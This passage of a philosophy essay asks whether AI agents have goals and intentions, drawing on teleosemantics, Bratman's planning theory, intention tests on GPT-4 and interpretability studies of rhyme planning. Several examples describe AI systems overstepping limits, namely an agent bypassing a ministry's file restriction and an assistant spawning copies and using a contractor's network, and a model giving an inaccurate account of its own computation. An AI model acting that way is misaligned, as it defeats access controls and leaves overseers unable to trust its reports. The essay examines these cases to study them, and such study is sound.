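Dretske saw a difficulty in the case of marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with magnetic north and so lead them down to safe sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. It seems fair to say either that the magnets have misrepresented where the safe water is or that they have correctly indicated the local magnetic field, depending on which we take to be their function. The agent's "closed page" pattern is ambiguous in the same way,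 since it might represent only the words "registered staff".

Dretske's first solution required that the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. An animal that can learn to recognise food by sight, by smell or by the sound of a tin opener has no fixed list of cues that its state could represent instead of food. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, after which the list is complete. Most deployed networks stop learning when their developers fix the parameters. Users can still give the agent a new cue in words, such as "a grey banner also means the page is closed", but this differs considerably from the conditioning Dretske had in mind. He later decided that a state could have content without meeting the learning requirement, though he kept the requirement for content that explains behaviour.

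### Millikan: what the user of a sign needs

Ruth Millikan looked instead at whatever uses a representation, which she called its consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. Some slaps can be false alarms, as long as enough were accurate for diving to have helped overall. The producer and consumer of a representation can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a state when something small and dark moves past, and its prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue. That response fed earlier frogs only when the thing was food, so for Millikan the state means frog food.

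David Papineau developed a similar theory at the same time and applied it to desires, so his version is more relevant here. He held that a desire is for the effect it was selected to produce. The content of a belief is then the condition that must hold for acting on the belief to satisfy the desire. If I go to the fridge because I want food, the belief I act on is that the fridge contains food.

One objection is that people can want things nobody has ever wanted. The encyclopedia's example is the desire to dance round a magnolia tree by starlight, wearing carrots for horns and half cabbages for breasts. If a desire got its content from its past, this one would have no content. The planner's agent raises the same problem, because its training probably never included hip operations in her region.

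Millikan's (1989) concept of a derived proper function could help. An item can inherit a function from the device that made it, if the device normally does its own job by making such items. Training may have selected a mechanism that turns instructions into internal states that steer the agent towards whatever the instructions describe. If this mechanism formed a state for the planner's request, that state would have the function of leading to the average wait, even if it was the first of its kind. Papineau could instead say that new desires are built from familiar concepts.

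Tools inherit functions too. In an example from *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery*, a screwdriver can get the function of driving a particular screw into a particular piece of wood because its user intends it to. If the agent is like the screwdriver, its goal is about hips only because the planner's goal is. The two cases differ internally, though, because nothing in a screwdriver forms a state about the screw and then uses that state to find it.

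### Is training the right kind of history?

Dretske doubted that ordinary machines had the history his theory required. He said that we use adding machines to add, but the machines don't literally add. He compared machines that people build to Swampman, an exact molecular copy of a living person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On theories like his, Swampman believes and wants nothing, because nothing inside him was selected or learned. Many people find this incredible and count it against the theories. Unlike Swampman, a trained network has the states it does because of how earlier versions of it performed, and the copies that a company runs descend from the trained original. The encyclopedia's entry on the Chinese room observes that Dretske's account apparently allows artificial systems to have beliefs if they acquire the right history through learning.

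*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection and that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The comparison with evolution is loose, because natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce at different rates, whereas training usually adjusts a single network in small steps. Justin Garson has proposed that keeping some items and discarding others could count as selection even if nothing reproduces, which would include the way brains keep some connections and lose others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) prefers Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, which requires much less evolutionary history.

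A more serious worry is circularity. These theories can explain original intentionality only if the process that confers functions doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and developers deliberately choose how a network is scored in training. But farmers also had purposes when they bred sheepdogs, and a sheepdog's perceptions are still about sheep. Once developers have chosen the scoring, training runs as mechanically as a natural process. On these theories, the network's states get their content from its training history, even though the developers' intentions explain why it has that history.

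*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can fix what a state means only if something downstream already uses that state in an organised way, so these theories assume some of what they might seem to explain. This matters more when we ask how a network that starts with random parameters first comes to represent anything than when we ask what the states of a finished network are about.

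What training selects for also depends on the stage. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that updates in pre-training depend on how probable a word is after the words before it, so a likely continuation is not penalised for being false. Later training does tend to penalise false or incoherent answers. According to Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière draw a similar line. They think that language models can have states about the world even though their only access to it is through words people have already used. But they think that predicting missing words hardly gives a model a function that involves the world, whereas later training trains it to bring its answers into line with the facts. They also suggest that a model may learn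 the rules of a game if its training text includes enough records of play. That seems plausible, since a list of moves leaves out very little of a board game, though written records leave out much more of what happens in a place like a hospital.

The argument from later training depends on who scores the answers. A rater can reward only what seems true to her, so the function she gives the network may be to produce answers that people like her accept.

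None of these arguments can rely only on the fact that a model's sentences mean something. "The average wait was 14 weeks" would be about waiting even on a scrap of paper from a shredder, because English speakers have given those words their meaning. Descartes thought the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances. Language models have weakened the connection between such language use and thought, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes. The review calls the tendency to see a mind behind any fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) stresses that the behaviour of those who respond to a signal determines what it means. If those who respond to a model's text are its readers, the meaning of the text tells us about the readers. To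 find the model's own goals, we have to look for states that the model itself uses.

### The coin at the end of the level

A 2022 experiment shows how hard it can be to say what a trained system's goal is. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. They called this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

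The policy-gradient formula helps explain how this could happen. Suppose that the agent either heads for the end of the level (*A*) or heads for the coin (*B*), and that *p* is the probability of *B*. Getting the coin scores 1. If the coin is somewhere else in a fraction ε of the training levels, and an agent that heads for the end always misses it there, *B* scores 1 on average and *A* scores 1 − ε. The average push towards *B* is then proportional to

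p(1 − p)ε.

When the coin is always at the end, ε is 0 and the scores don't favour the coin. Which tendency the agent acquires then depends on which one the network happens to learn more easily. If the coin were elsewhere in one level in fifty, the push at *p* = 0.5 would be 0.005. That push is small but always in the same direction, so it would add up over many attempts.

Papineau's formula suggests that the agent's goal was the coin. The tendency to run to the end survived training because it led to the coin, so reaching the coin is the effect the tendency was selected for. On this view, when the coin was moved and the agent still ran to the end, it was seeking the coin in the wrong place. This is hard to accept, because the agent would run straight past a coin on its way.

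Paul Pietroski invented a similar case as an objection to Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation makes some of them see red and enjoy it. Each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu therefore means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski found this implausible, because if you planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan later accepted that her theory has this consequence. Planting the flag would affect the kimu in roughly the way that moving the coin affected the agent.

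Fodor thought such cases were fatal, because if two things always occur together, selection can't favour responding to one over responding to the other. The usual answer is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump and thump, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so hearts are for pumping. Likewise, in CoinRun the score came from the coin, not from the end of the level. But the agent got the coin by reaching the end, so reaching the end helped cause the reward, whereas thumping is only a side effect. In the same way, the frog got fed *by* snapping at small dark things.

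Karen Neander's solution for perception is that a system can have been selected only for responding to things that affect it. A frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so its visual state represents something small, dark and moving. If we extend this idea to goals, and the coin didn't affect where the trained agent ran, then the coin was never its goal. I think this is the better answer for anyone who has to rely on such a system, because it would have led us to expect what the agent did. But this doesn't show that the goal was the end of the level. The agent might only have acquired a habit of moving in one direction, and we would need to test it on levels with a different layout to find out.

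The CoinRun agent was a small network that nobody could instruct in words. People can tell a current language-model agent that the coin has moved, or that a correct figure matters more than a quick one, and this may change what it does. Such instructions don't remove the problem, because training also shaped how the agent responds to them. If following instructions and pleasing a scorer always went together in training, the scores alone would not favour either goal.

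### When a state represents a goal

Goals and beliefs can have the same content. The planner may believe that waiting lists are short, or want them to be. If the lists turn out to be long, she should give up the belief, but she can keep the goal and try to shorten the lists. A state that carries information about an outcome therefore represents a goal only if some part of the system uses it to choose actions, it lasts while the outcome has not been achieved, and the gap between the goal and the current situation affects what the system does next.

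A thermostat's dial does all this, but according to Dretske and Millikan, it lacks a history that would make its setting about temperature without help from the people who designed and read it. A state in a trained network might have both the role and the history.

There is better evidence for belief-like states than for goals. For example, researchers altered a model's internal record of an Othello board, and this changed the model's moves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that such results suggest large language models can meet the main philosophical requirements for representation. But that record was not a goal, and decoding an agent's task from its internal activity would not show that the agent has one either. The network processes the instructions as part of its text, so we should expect to find traces of them in that activity whether or not they guide its behavior.

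A better experiment would take the state that supposedly represents "find the average wait", put it into a run with different instructions, and see whether the agent starts looking for waiting times. Even if it did, its goal might be to find either the correct figure or one a scorer would accept.

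## Intentions and plans

Even if some state in the planner's agent were about waits for hip operations, and steered the agent towards finding them, it might not be an intention. The planner has goals she has never acted on, and some of them conflict. She would like to spend Thursday at home, but also to speak at that day's budget meeting. Once she intends to speak, she has to get her figure by Wednesday night, and she can no longer spend the day at home. Philosophers have tried to explain this change by looking at what a person knows about her own action, what causes it, and how it fits into her plans.

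### Asking "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe held in *Intention* (1957) that someone acts intentionally if we can ask "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason for acting in reply. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), illustrate this with a man sketching a robot. He is moving his pencil to draw a robot, and he is drawing a robot to express his enthusiasm for working with AI. Each answer describes more of what he is doing, and the last gives the intention with which he acts. If his pencil squeaks and someone asks why he is making that noise, he may say that he hadn't noticed. In that case the question doesn't apply, and the squeaking isn't intentional.

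The man also knows, without having to watch his hand, that he is drawing a robot. Anscombe called this practical knowledge and made it a condition of acting intentionally. Davidson objected with the case of someone who presses hard on a form to make ten carbon copies. The writer may doubt that the tenth copy is coming out, but if it does, he has made it intentionally. So the condition is probably too strict, at least if it requires knowing that the action is succeeding.

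The planner's agent can answer "Why?" fluently. If asked about the older file, it would probably write that the page was closed and that the planner needed the figure. But its earlier requests are in the text it reads, so it could infer this answer from the record, as a stranger could. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a clear mismatch between an explanation and a process when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum and another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People can't report what their neurons do either, and Anscombe was asking for reasons rather than mechanisms, but a person who had carried the 1 would know that she had done so.

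There is some evidence on the other side. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers planted patterns of activity representing known concepts inside models and asked the models what they noticed. In some scenarios, the models detected and correctly named the planted concept. In one experiment, the researchers put an out-of-place word into a model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually answered that it had not, but it was more likely to answer that it had if the researchers had planted the matching concept in its earlier activity, so it was using something besides the written record. Anscombe might have called this observation too, though of internal activity rather than text, and the planted concept shows that such observation can mislead.

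Zhang and Varshney think no such finding could be enough. They hold that reasons get their meaning from exchanges between conscious beings, so an AI system's explanations only simulate giving reasons. They assume without argument that AI systems aren't conscious. Their paper gives someone who doubts that intention requires consciousness little reason to change her mind.

### Acting because of a reason

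A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the planner has a reason to phone the ministry, which is to get her figure, but phones only to chat with a friend who works there. This is why Davidson argued in 1963 that when someone acts for a reason, the desire and belief that make up that reason must also cause the action.

He later found a serious problem with this. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief have caused the movement that they would justify, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In a related case from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew driving to his uncle's house to murder him gets so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian,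 who turns out to be the uncle.

Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to count as intentional. A common answer is that the intention must guide the movement as it happens. If the climber's intention had been guiding his hand, the hand would have opened slowly had he decided to let the rope out slowly. But his hand was shaking, and it would have opened the same way whatever he had decided.

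Deviant causal chains can also occur in software. Suppose the planner's agent writes in its reasoning trace that it could fetch the older file but had better ask her first, and happens to write the file's address in the form that the surrounding program treats as a request. The program fetches the file. The agent's representation of the act caused the act, but only because the program was badly written. An investigator who read both the trace and the server's log might easily conclude that the agent had decided to fetch the file.

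### Plans for people with limited time

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) turned from actions in progress to plans for the future. People have little time to think, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. He argued that intentions help because they do three things that desires don't.

An intention tends to persist once formed. After the planner has decided to speak at the meeting, she doesn't reconsider every hour, though she should if the hospital catches fire. She also has to work out the means, such as where to get the figure and how to show it. Her intention rules out options that conflict with it, so she turns down an invitation for Thursday without comparing its merits with those of the meeting. She can want both the meeting and a day at home, but she can't rationally intend both if she knows she can't do both.

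These roles also distinguish what a person intends from what she merely expects. The planner may know that her talk will annoy a colleague. If annoying him were part of her plan, she would look for ways to do it and try something else if he seemed pleased. She does neither, because his annoyance is only a side effect of her plan.

### Commitment as a data structure

Bratman's account appealed to computer scientists, whose programs also had limited time to think. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a logical definition of intention built on what they called a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

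1. it believes that *p* is false now;
2. it wants *p* to be true later;
3. it will go on wanting this at least until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

The third condition formalizes resistance to reconsideration. To intend *p*, the agent must also have a plan that it believes will bring *p* about. The nephew had a plan for killing his uncle, but it did not include running over a pedestrian.

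Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the best-known version, the belief-desire-intention agent, in the 1990s. Such a program separately stores information it treats as true (beliefs), goals it could pursue (desires) and commitments it has made (intentions). On each cycle it updates its beliefs from new input, lists its options, rejects those that conflict with its current commitments, adopts a plan and carries out the next step.

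Rao and Georgeff distinguished three policies for dropping an intention. If the planner's agent were blindly committed to finding the average wait, it would keep looking until it believed it had the figure, even after the ministry announced that it had never compiled one. A single-minded agent would stop on reading that announcement. An open-minded agent would also stop if finding the figure were no longer one of its goals, perhaps because the planner had cancelled her talk. The best policy depends on the environment. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff ran agents in a simulated grid world and found that those that rarely reconsidered their intentions did well when the world changed slowly, while those that reconsidered more often did better when it changed fast.

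Labeling one of these stores "intentions" does not give a program intentions. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized colleagues who named a procedure UNDERSTAND and took the name as evidence of what it did. He suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) finds that several newer systems represent intentions as lists of numbers inside a neural network. The label is even less informative for these systems, because nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is committed to doing.

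Even without its label, the store may still play the roles Bratman described, which are to hold a commitment steady, generate sub-tasks and filter options. Someone who thinks intending is just playing these roles should count the store's entries as intentions. Someone who follows Searle will reply that the entries are about waiting times only because the programmer says so. The lack of a labelled store doesn't show that a system lacks intentions either, since humans have intentions and nobody has found such a store in a human brain. A language-model agent has no such store unless its developers add one, so we have to look for the roles themselves.

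### Intended effects and side effects

A different line of work ignores plans over time and defines the intention with which an agent performs a single act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that the agent has probabilities for what might happen and a utility for each outcome. Their idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have bothered to act had the act made no difference to that outcome. Let *a* be the act, *a*′ an alternative and *O* a set of outcomes. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if

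EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it),

where EU is expected utility, and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. An outcome also counts as intended if it belongs to such a set.

Suppose the planner's agent can either fetch the older file or report failure. It rates getting the figure at 10 and making the extra request at −1. It also foresees that the request will set off an alert at the ministry, which it rates at −2. Fetching the file then has a total value of 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and reporting failure has a value of 0.

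If the planner is guaranteed to get the figure whatever the agent does, reporting failure becomes worth 10. That is more than the 7 for fetching the file, so the agent no longer has a reason to fetch it. This shows that the agent intended to get her the figure. If the alert is guaranteed instead, reporting failure is worth −2 and fetching the file is still better, so the alert was a side effect that the agent foresaw but didn't intend. Guaranteeing both would make reporting failure worth 8, which is also more than 7, but the alert still doesn't count as intended, because guaranteeing the figure alone was enough to change the agent's choice.

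Did the agent intend to get round the ministry's restriction? The answer depends on how we describe the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a well-known puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. If the description has separate entries for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, then whoever pulls the lever intends the first but not the second. If it has only one entry, for his death, she intends his death. Similarly, if "reached the file server" and "broke the restriction" are separate entries, and only the first helps to produce the figure, the agent didn't intend to break the restriction. But a burglar doesn't intend to break the law in this sense either, since she would be just as happy if taking the jewellery were legal. (Some legal definitions of intent also cover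 side effects that the person knew were almost certain.)

Under this definition, what someone intends also depends on which alternatives we compare. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is a second job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents. This matches how people talk, but two observers with the same facts can reach different answers.

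Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an intended action separately. The agent must have had at least one other option, and must have expected the action to do at least as well as any other. They say that the climber had no option left when his grip gave way, so he didn't intend to let go. The verdict is right, but the modeller has to decide beforehand that his hand was out of his control, which is what needed explaining about the deviant chain. Their definition also seems to imply that a woman who takes a third drink while expecting to be better off without it does not drink it intentionally.

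Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner move from intending to affect something to intending a particular result. They imagine a program that recommends films and scores a point whenever the user watches. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program a very high score that it did nothing to earn. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition picks out the best possible result, so it implies that the program intends the viewing by sleepers and not the ordinary viewing it brings about. Ward and colleagues therefore define intention separately for each set of circumstances. An agent intends a result only in those circumstances where guaranteeing it would remove the agent's reason to act. They prove that, under this definition, an agent never intends what it thinks it can't influence.

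These definitions need the agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody can look up for a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore added a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every change and departs from its usual behaviour only when it strictly gains.

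A drawback of the behavioural version is that it also attributes intentions to very simple systems. If someone warms a room with a second heater, the thermostat leaves the boiler off, so under this definition it seems to have intended the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues allow that the definition may cover a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. They also say that they are not defining intentions for the future, which were Bratman's subject. They do claim to capture commitment, on the grounds that an agent that chooses a whole policy has fixed its later decisions. But a thermostat's later decisions are fixed too, even though it has never had a reason to reconsider them.

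### Testing GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4 and presented their work in May 2024. In one exchange, a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. They count this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help, because its advice changed once help was guaranteed.

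In a second test, the instructions gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it simply agreed, but if the user had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. The apple case is a useful control because it shows that naming just any fruit didn't end the attempt. In a further version, the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed "monkey" first, hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and turned to "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

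In the last test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive in English. If we apply the definition mechanically, GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make the explosive, since it stopped translating once he had the knowledge anyway. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the French text described until the user named it, much as the nephew didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit name led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. The experimenters wanted the added sentence to guarantee an outcome and change nothing else, but under either explanation it changed something else.

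The other tests have the same problem. The experimenters guaranteed each outcome by adding words to a prompt, so, as with List's counterfactuals, those words may have triggered the new reply directly. The researchers present these exchanges as demonstrations, and the model they used is now more than three years old. Newer models would probably pass more reliably, but the objection would still apply.

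### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known search for an internal state that determines in advance what a model will do is Anthropic's 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line, about a man who sees a carrot, ends in "grab it", and the model's second line ends in "starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model, which writes one token at a time, looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

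The researchers broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable concept. At the line break before the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the second line, which sets up a comparison with a rabbit.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit". When they added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the added word 70 per cent of the time, usually by writing a new sentence that led to it. Making the same change elsewhere in the text had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

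This intervention changed the model's internal state while the poem's first line stayed the same, which the GPT-4 tests did not do. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned this kind of intervention into a definition of planning with two conditions. The first, forward planning, requires that a representation of a later word cause the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, requires that the representation also cause the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. Predicting a model's later words from its activity is not enough to show planning, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would be easy to predict without needing to plan.

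Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, a family of openly available models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and boosting them fivefold in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely.

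Couplets gave a weaker result. The researchers turned down the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and turned up those for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so they were planning forward. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the words the models would have written without the change. Most of the time the model seemed to write freely until the line was nearly over, and only then retrieve the sound it had to match from the earlier text.

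Other work from 2026 also mostly suggests that size matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, but that this information was not clearly concentrated there in the small Qwen and Llama models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) did not reproduce the Anthropic result in small open models across 8,640 composed lines. A change made at the line break almost completely determined the next token, but its effect disappeared within six words, and the models chose the rhyme only as they wrote it. Its results don't show whether the models were too small to plan or planned in a form that its tools couldn't detect. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes checking for backward planning by removing the poem's first line and seeing whether the second line alone still leads a model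 to the same last word. It reports that steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 towards a new rhyme tends to change the middle of the line as well as the end.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning comes late. In pre-training, the next token always comes from the human text, so the text supplies the "an" even when the model has failed to prepare for "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own words, so poor preparation makes its later text worse. If that is right, the training that turns language models into agents should also encourage planning, though these experiments don't test this.

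### Plans or predictions

A state that stands for "rabbit" before the line begins could be a prediction of how the line will end rather than an intention to end it that way. Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up the same, but if both say butter and the man comes home with margarine, his mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote.

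"Intention-like representations in language models?", a paper by the philosopher Iwan Williams discussed in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, looks for states that resemble intentions as distinct from beliefs. One feature he considers is directive function, the job of bringing about what the state represents, as the shopper's list does. The model rewrote its line to match the planted "green", which is good evidence that the state has a directive role. But a model in pre-training reads other people's poems, and the same features would presumably become active at the line break of a human poet's couplet, where they could only forecast what the poet wrote next. Perhaps the same state is a forecast when the model is reading someone else's writing and a directive when it is writing its own.

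Bratman's roles for intentions give a stricter test. The planned word best fits the role of guiding the choice of means, since "rabbit" helped to select a comparison that would lead to it, and "accountant" helped to select "an". GPT-4's use of "monkey" looks similar over a longer stretch, although the only evidence in that case is what GPT-4 wrote.

The model does much worse at ruling out options. At the line break, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and when the researchers suppressed one, the model used the other. A person can consider two endings at once but can't intend the line to end in both, so the features at that point seem more like options under consideration than a decision. The model may settle on one ending as it writes, but nobody has identified when the other stops being available.

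There is little evidence on whether a model's plans resist reconsideration. A model finishes a couplet in a few seconds, so there is hardly any time for anything to challenge its plan. One could test this by inserting an awkward word halfway through the line and seeing whether the model still ends the line with "rabbit" or changes its ending. In the small open models, the planted state faded before anything could challenge it.

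Some philosophers doubt that this search can succeed. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching internal features to beliefs or intentions is too fragile unless it is anchored in behaviour. That seems right for the rhyme experiment, where the features would mean little if altering them had not changed the poem. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* likewise examines dispositions to act as well as internal representations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go much further, arguing that a model's words could have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lay behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. A state that selects a rhyme doesn't refute this, because a model could choose a word without meaning anything by it.

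A language-model agent can also write its plan down. If the planner's agent begins with a list of steps, the list stays in its text and affects each later request, so the list might play all three of Bratman's roles over an hour's work. Part of the intention would then be in a document rather than in the network. But an agent that repeats a failed request twenty times may be showing blind commitment, or it may only be continuing a pattern in its own text. To distinguish these, the planner could tell the agent halfway through that she had cancelled her talk and no longer needed the figure. An agent that was open-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense would drop the search and any sub-tasks that served only the search, and would take up options that the search had ruled out.

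## Whose goals they are

Suppose the planner's agent runs out of room for more text, so it writes a page of notes and stops. A second run of the same model reads the notes and carries on looking for the average wait. We would say that the search continued, but it isn't clear what was searching, since the two runs share only the model's parameters and the notes, and may have used different computers. It also isn't clear that the search was ever the machine's, since the planner asked for it and she is the one who wants the result. A purposeful agent acts for goals of its own, so we need to know both what the agent is and what makes a goal its own.

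### Which thing has the goal

Deciding what "it" refers to is known as the individuation problem. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe this as the problem of saying which processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They point out that even someone who regards a model's beliefs and desires as a useful fiction still has to decide which outputs the fiction covers.

If planners at two hospitals give the same product the same task on the same afternoon, one agent may stop at the ministry's notice and report failure while the other bypasses it. If the goals belong to the trained model, the same model has both obeyed the notice and ignored it. Beckmann and Butlin list three reasons why David Chalmers rejects the model as the thing that has the goals. It is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, as something learning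 from the conversation would. And its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent description fits it. The last reason matters most here, because a model that writes a villain's speech for one user and a doctor's letter for another has no obvious single aim.

The computer that runs the model is an even worse candidate for the goal's owner. Companies may process successive steps of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can work on several conversations at once. If the goal belonged to the hardware, the search for the waiting time would change owners several times in an afternoon, and each owner would also be pursuing the unrelated goals of other users.

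Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that these are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Such an entity can be real even if it is spread over many machines. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which customers can fill and empty even though it also runs on computers around the world. On this view, the two planners dealt with two quasi-agents that had different priorities, and neither quasi-agent was inconsistent.

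Some products switch models during a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin use "virtual instance" for one model's part in one conversation, so each switch creates a new instance. Chalmers prefers the "thread", a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. The agent that continued from a page of notes is a borderline case for him, because the notes leave out most of what the earlier run had read.

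The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation. A language model computes each token in a separate pass through the network. Birch says that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, which is far less than the memories, desires and character that connect a person's morning to her afternoon. He calls the impression of a lasting conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

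Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps have a much richer connection. As the network processes each token, it stores lists of numbers at every layer, and it consults them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

of these links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. So when the planner's agent writes its second request, it uses what the network worked out while reading the notice, as well as the words of the notice.

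Birch could correctly answer that the weights and the transcript determine all these numbers, so another computer could rebuild them from scratch. But that doesn't mean the numbers have no effect. Even a state that computers can rebuild at any time might last and guide action in the way that a goal requires.

### The character and the group

The goal could also belong to a character that the model plays. The pseudonymous writer Janus (2022) and Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described language models as able to play almost any role. Revenge is Hamlet's goal, not the actor's, and the search for a waiting time would likewise be the goal of a helpful assistant that the model portrays. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan warns that the model generates a set of possible characters "in superposition" rather than playing one well-defined character fixed at the start of the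 dialogue. If we reran the planner's agent several times from the moment the notice arrived, some continuations might fit a scrupulous assistant and others a merely resourceful one. On this account, earlier events need not have determined which one the planner was dealing with.

Beckmann and Butlin think this picture understates how much developers now do to give a model a fixed character. Anthropic, for example, trains its models using a document that describes Claude's character and values. There is also evidence that characters have a stable basis inside the network. When researchers trained models on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, the models began to act like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates: the character within a single conversation and the character that a model sustains across many. If we choose the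 second, the agents that treated the notice differently could be one character that behaved well on one occasion and badly on another.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character emerges as the user and the model each try to predict the other, and that one character can depend on several models. This seems plausible for a long chat with a companion. It fits the planner's agent less well, because the planner contributed nothing between her opening request and the figure's arrival.

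Goals are harder still to attribute when AI systems act in groups. The legal scholars and philosophers Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe an invented case in *How to Count AIs*. A user lets an assistant speed up his home internet, and it starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The case shows how hard it may be to count the agents involved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose drawing each agent's boundaries around a coherent set of goals.

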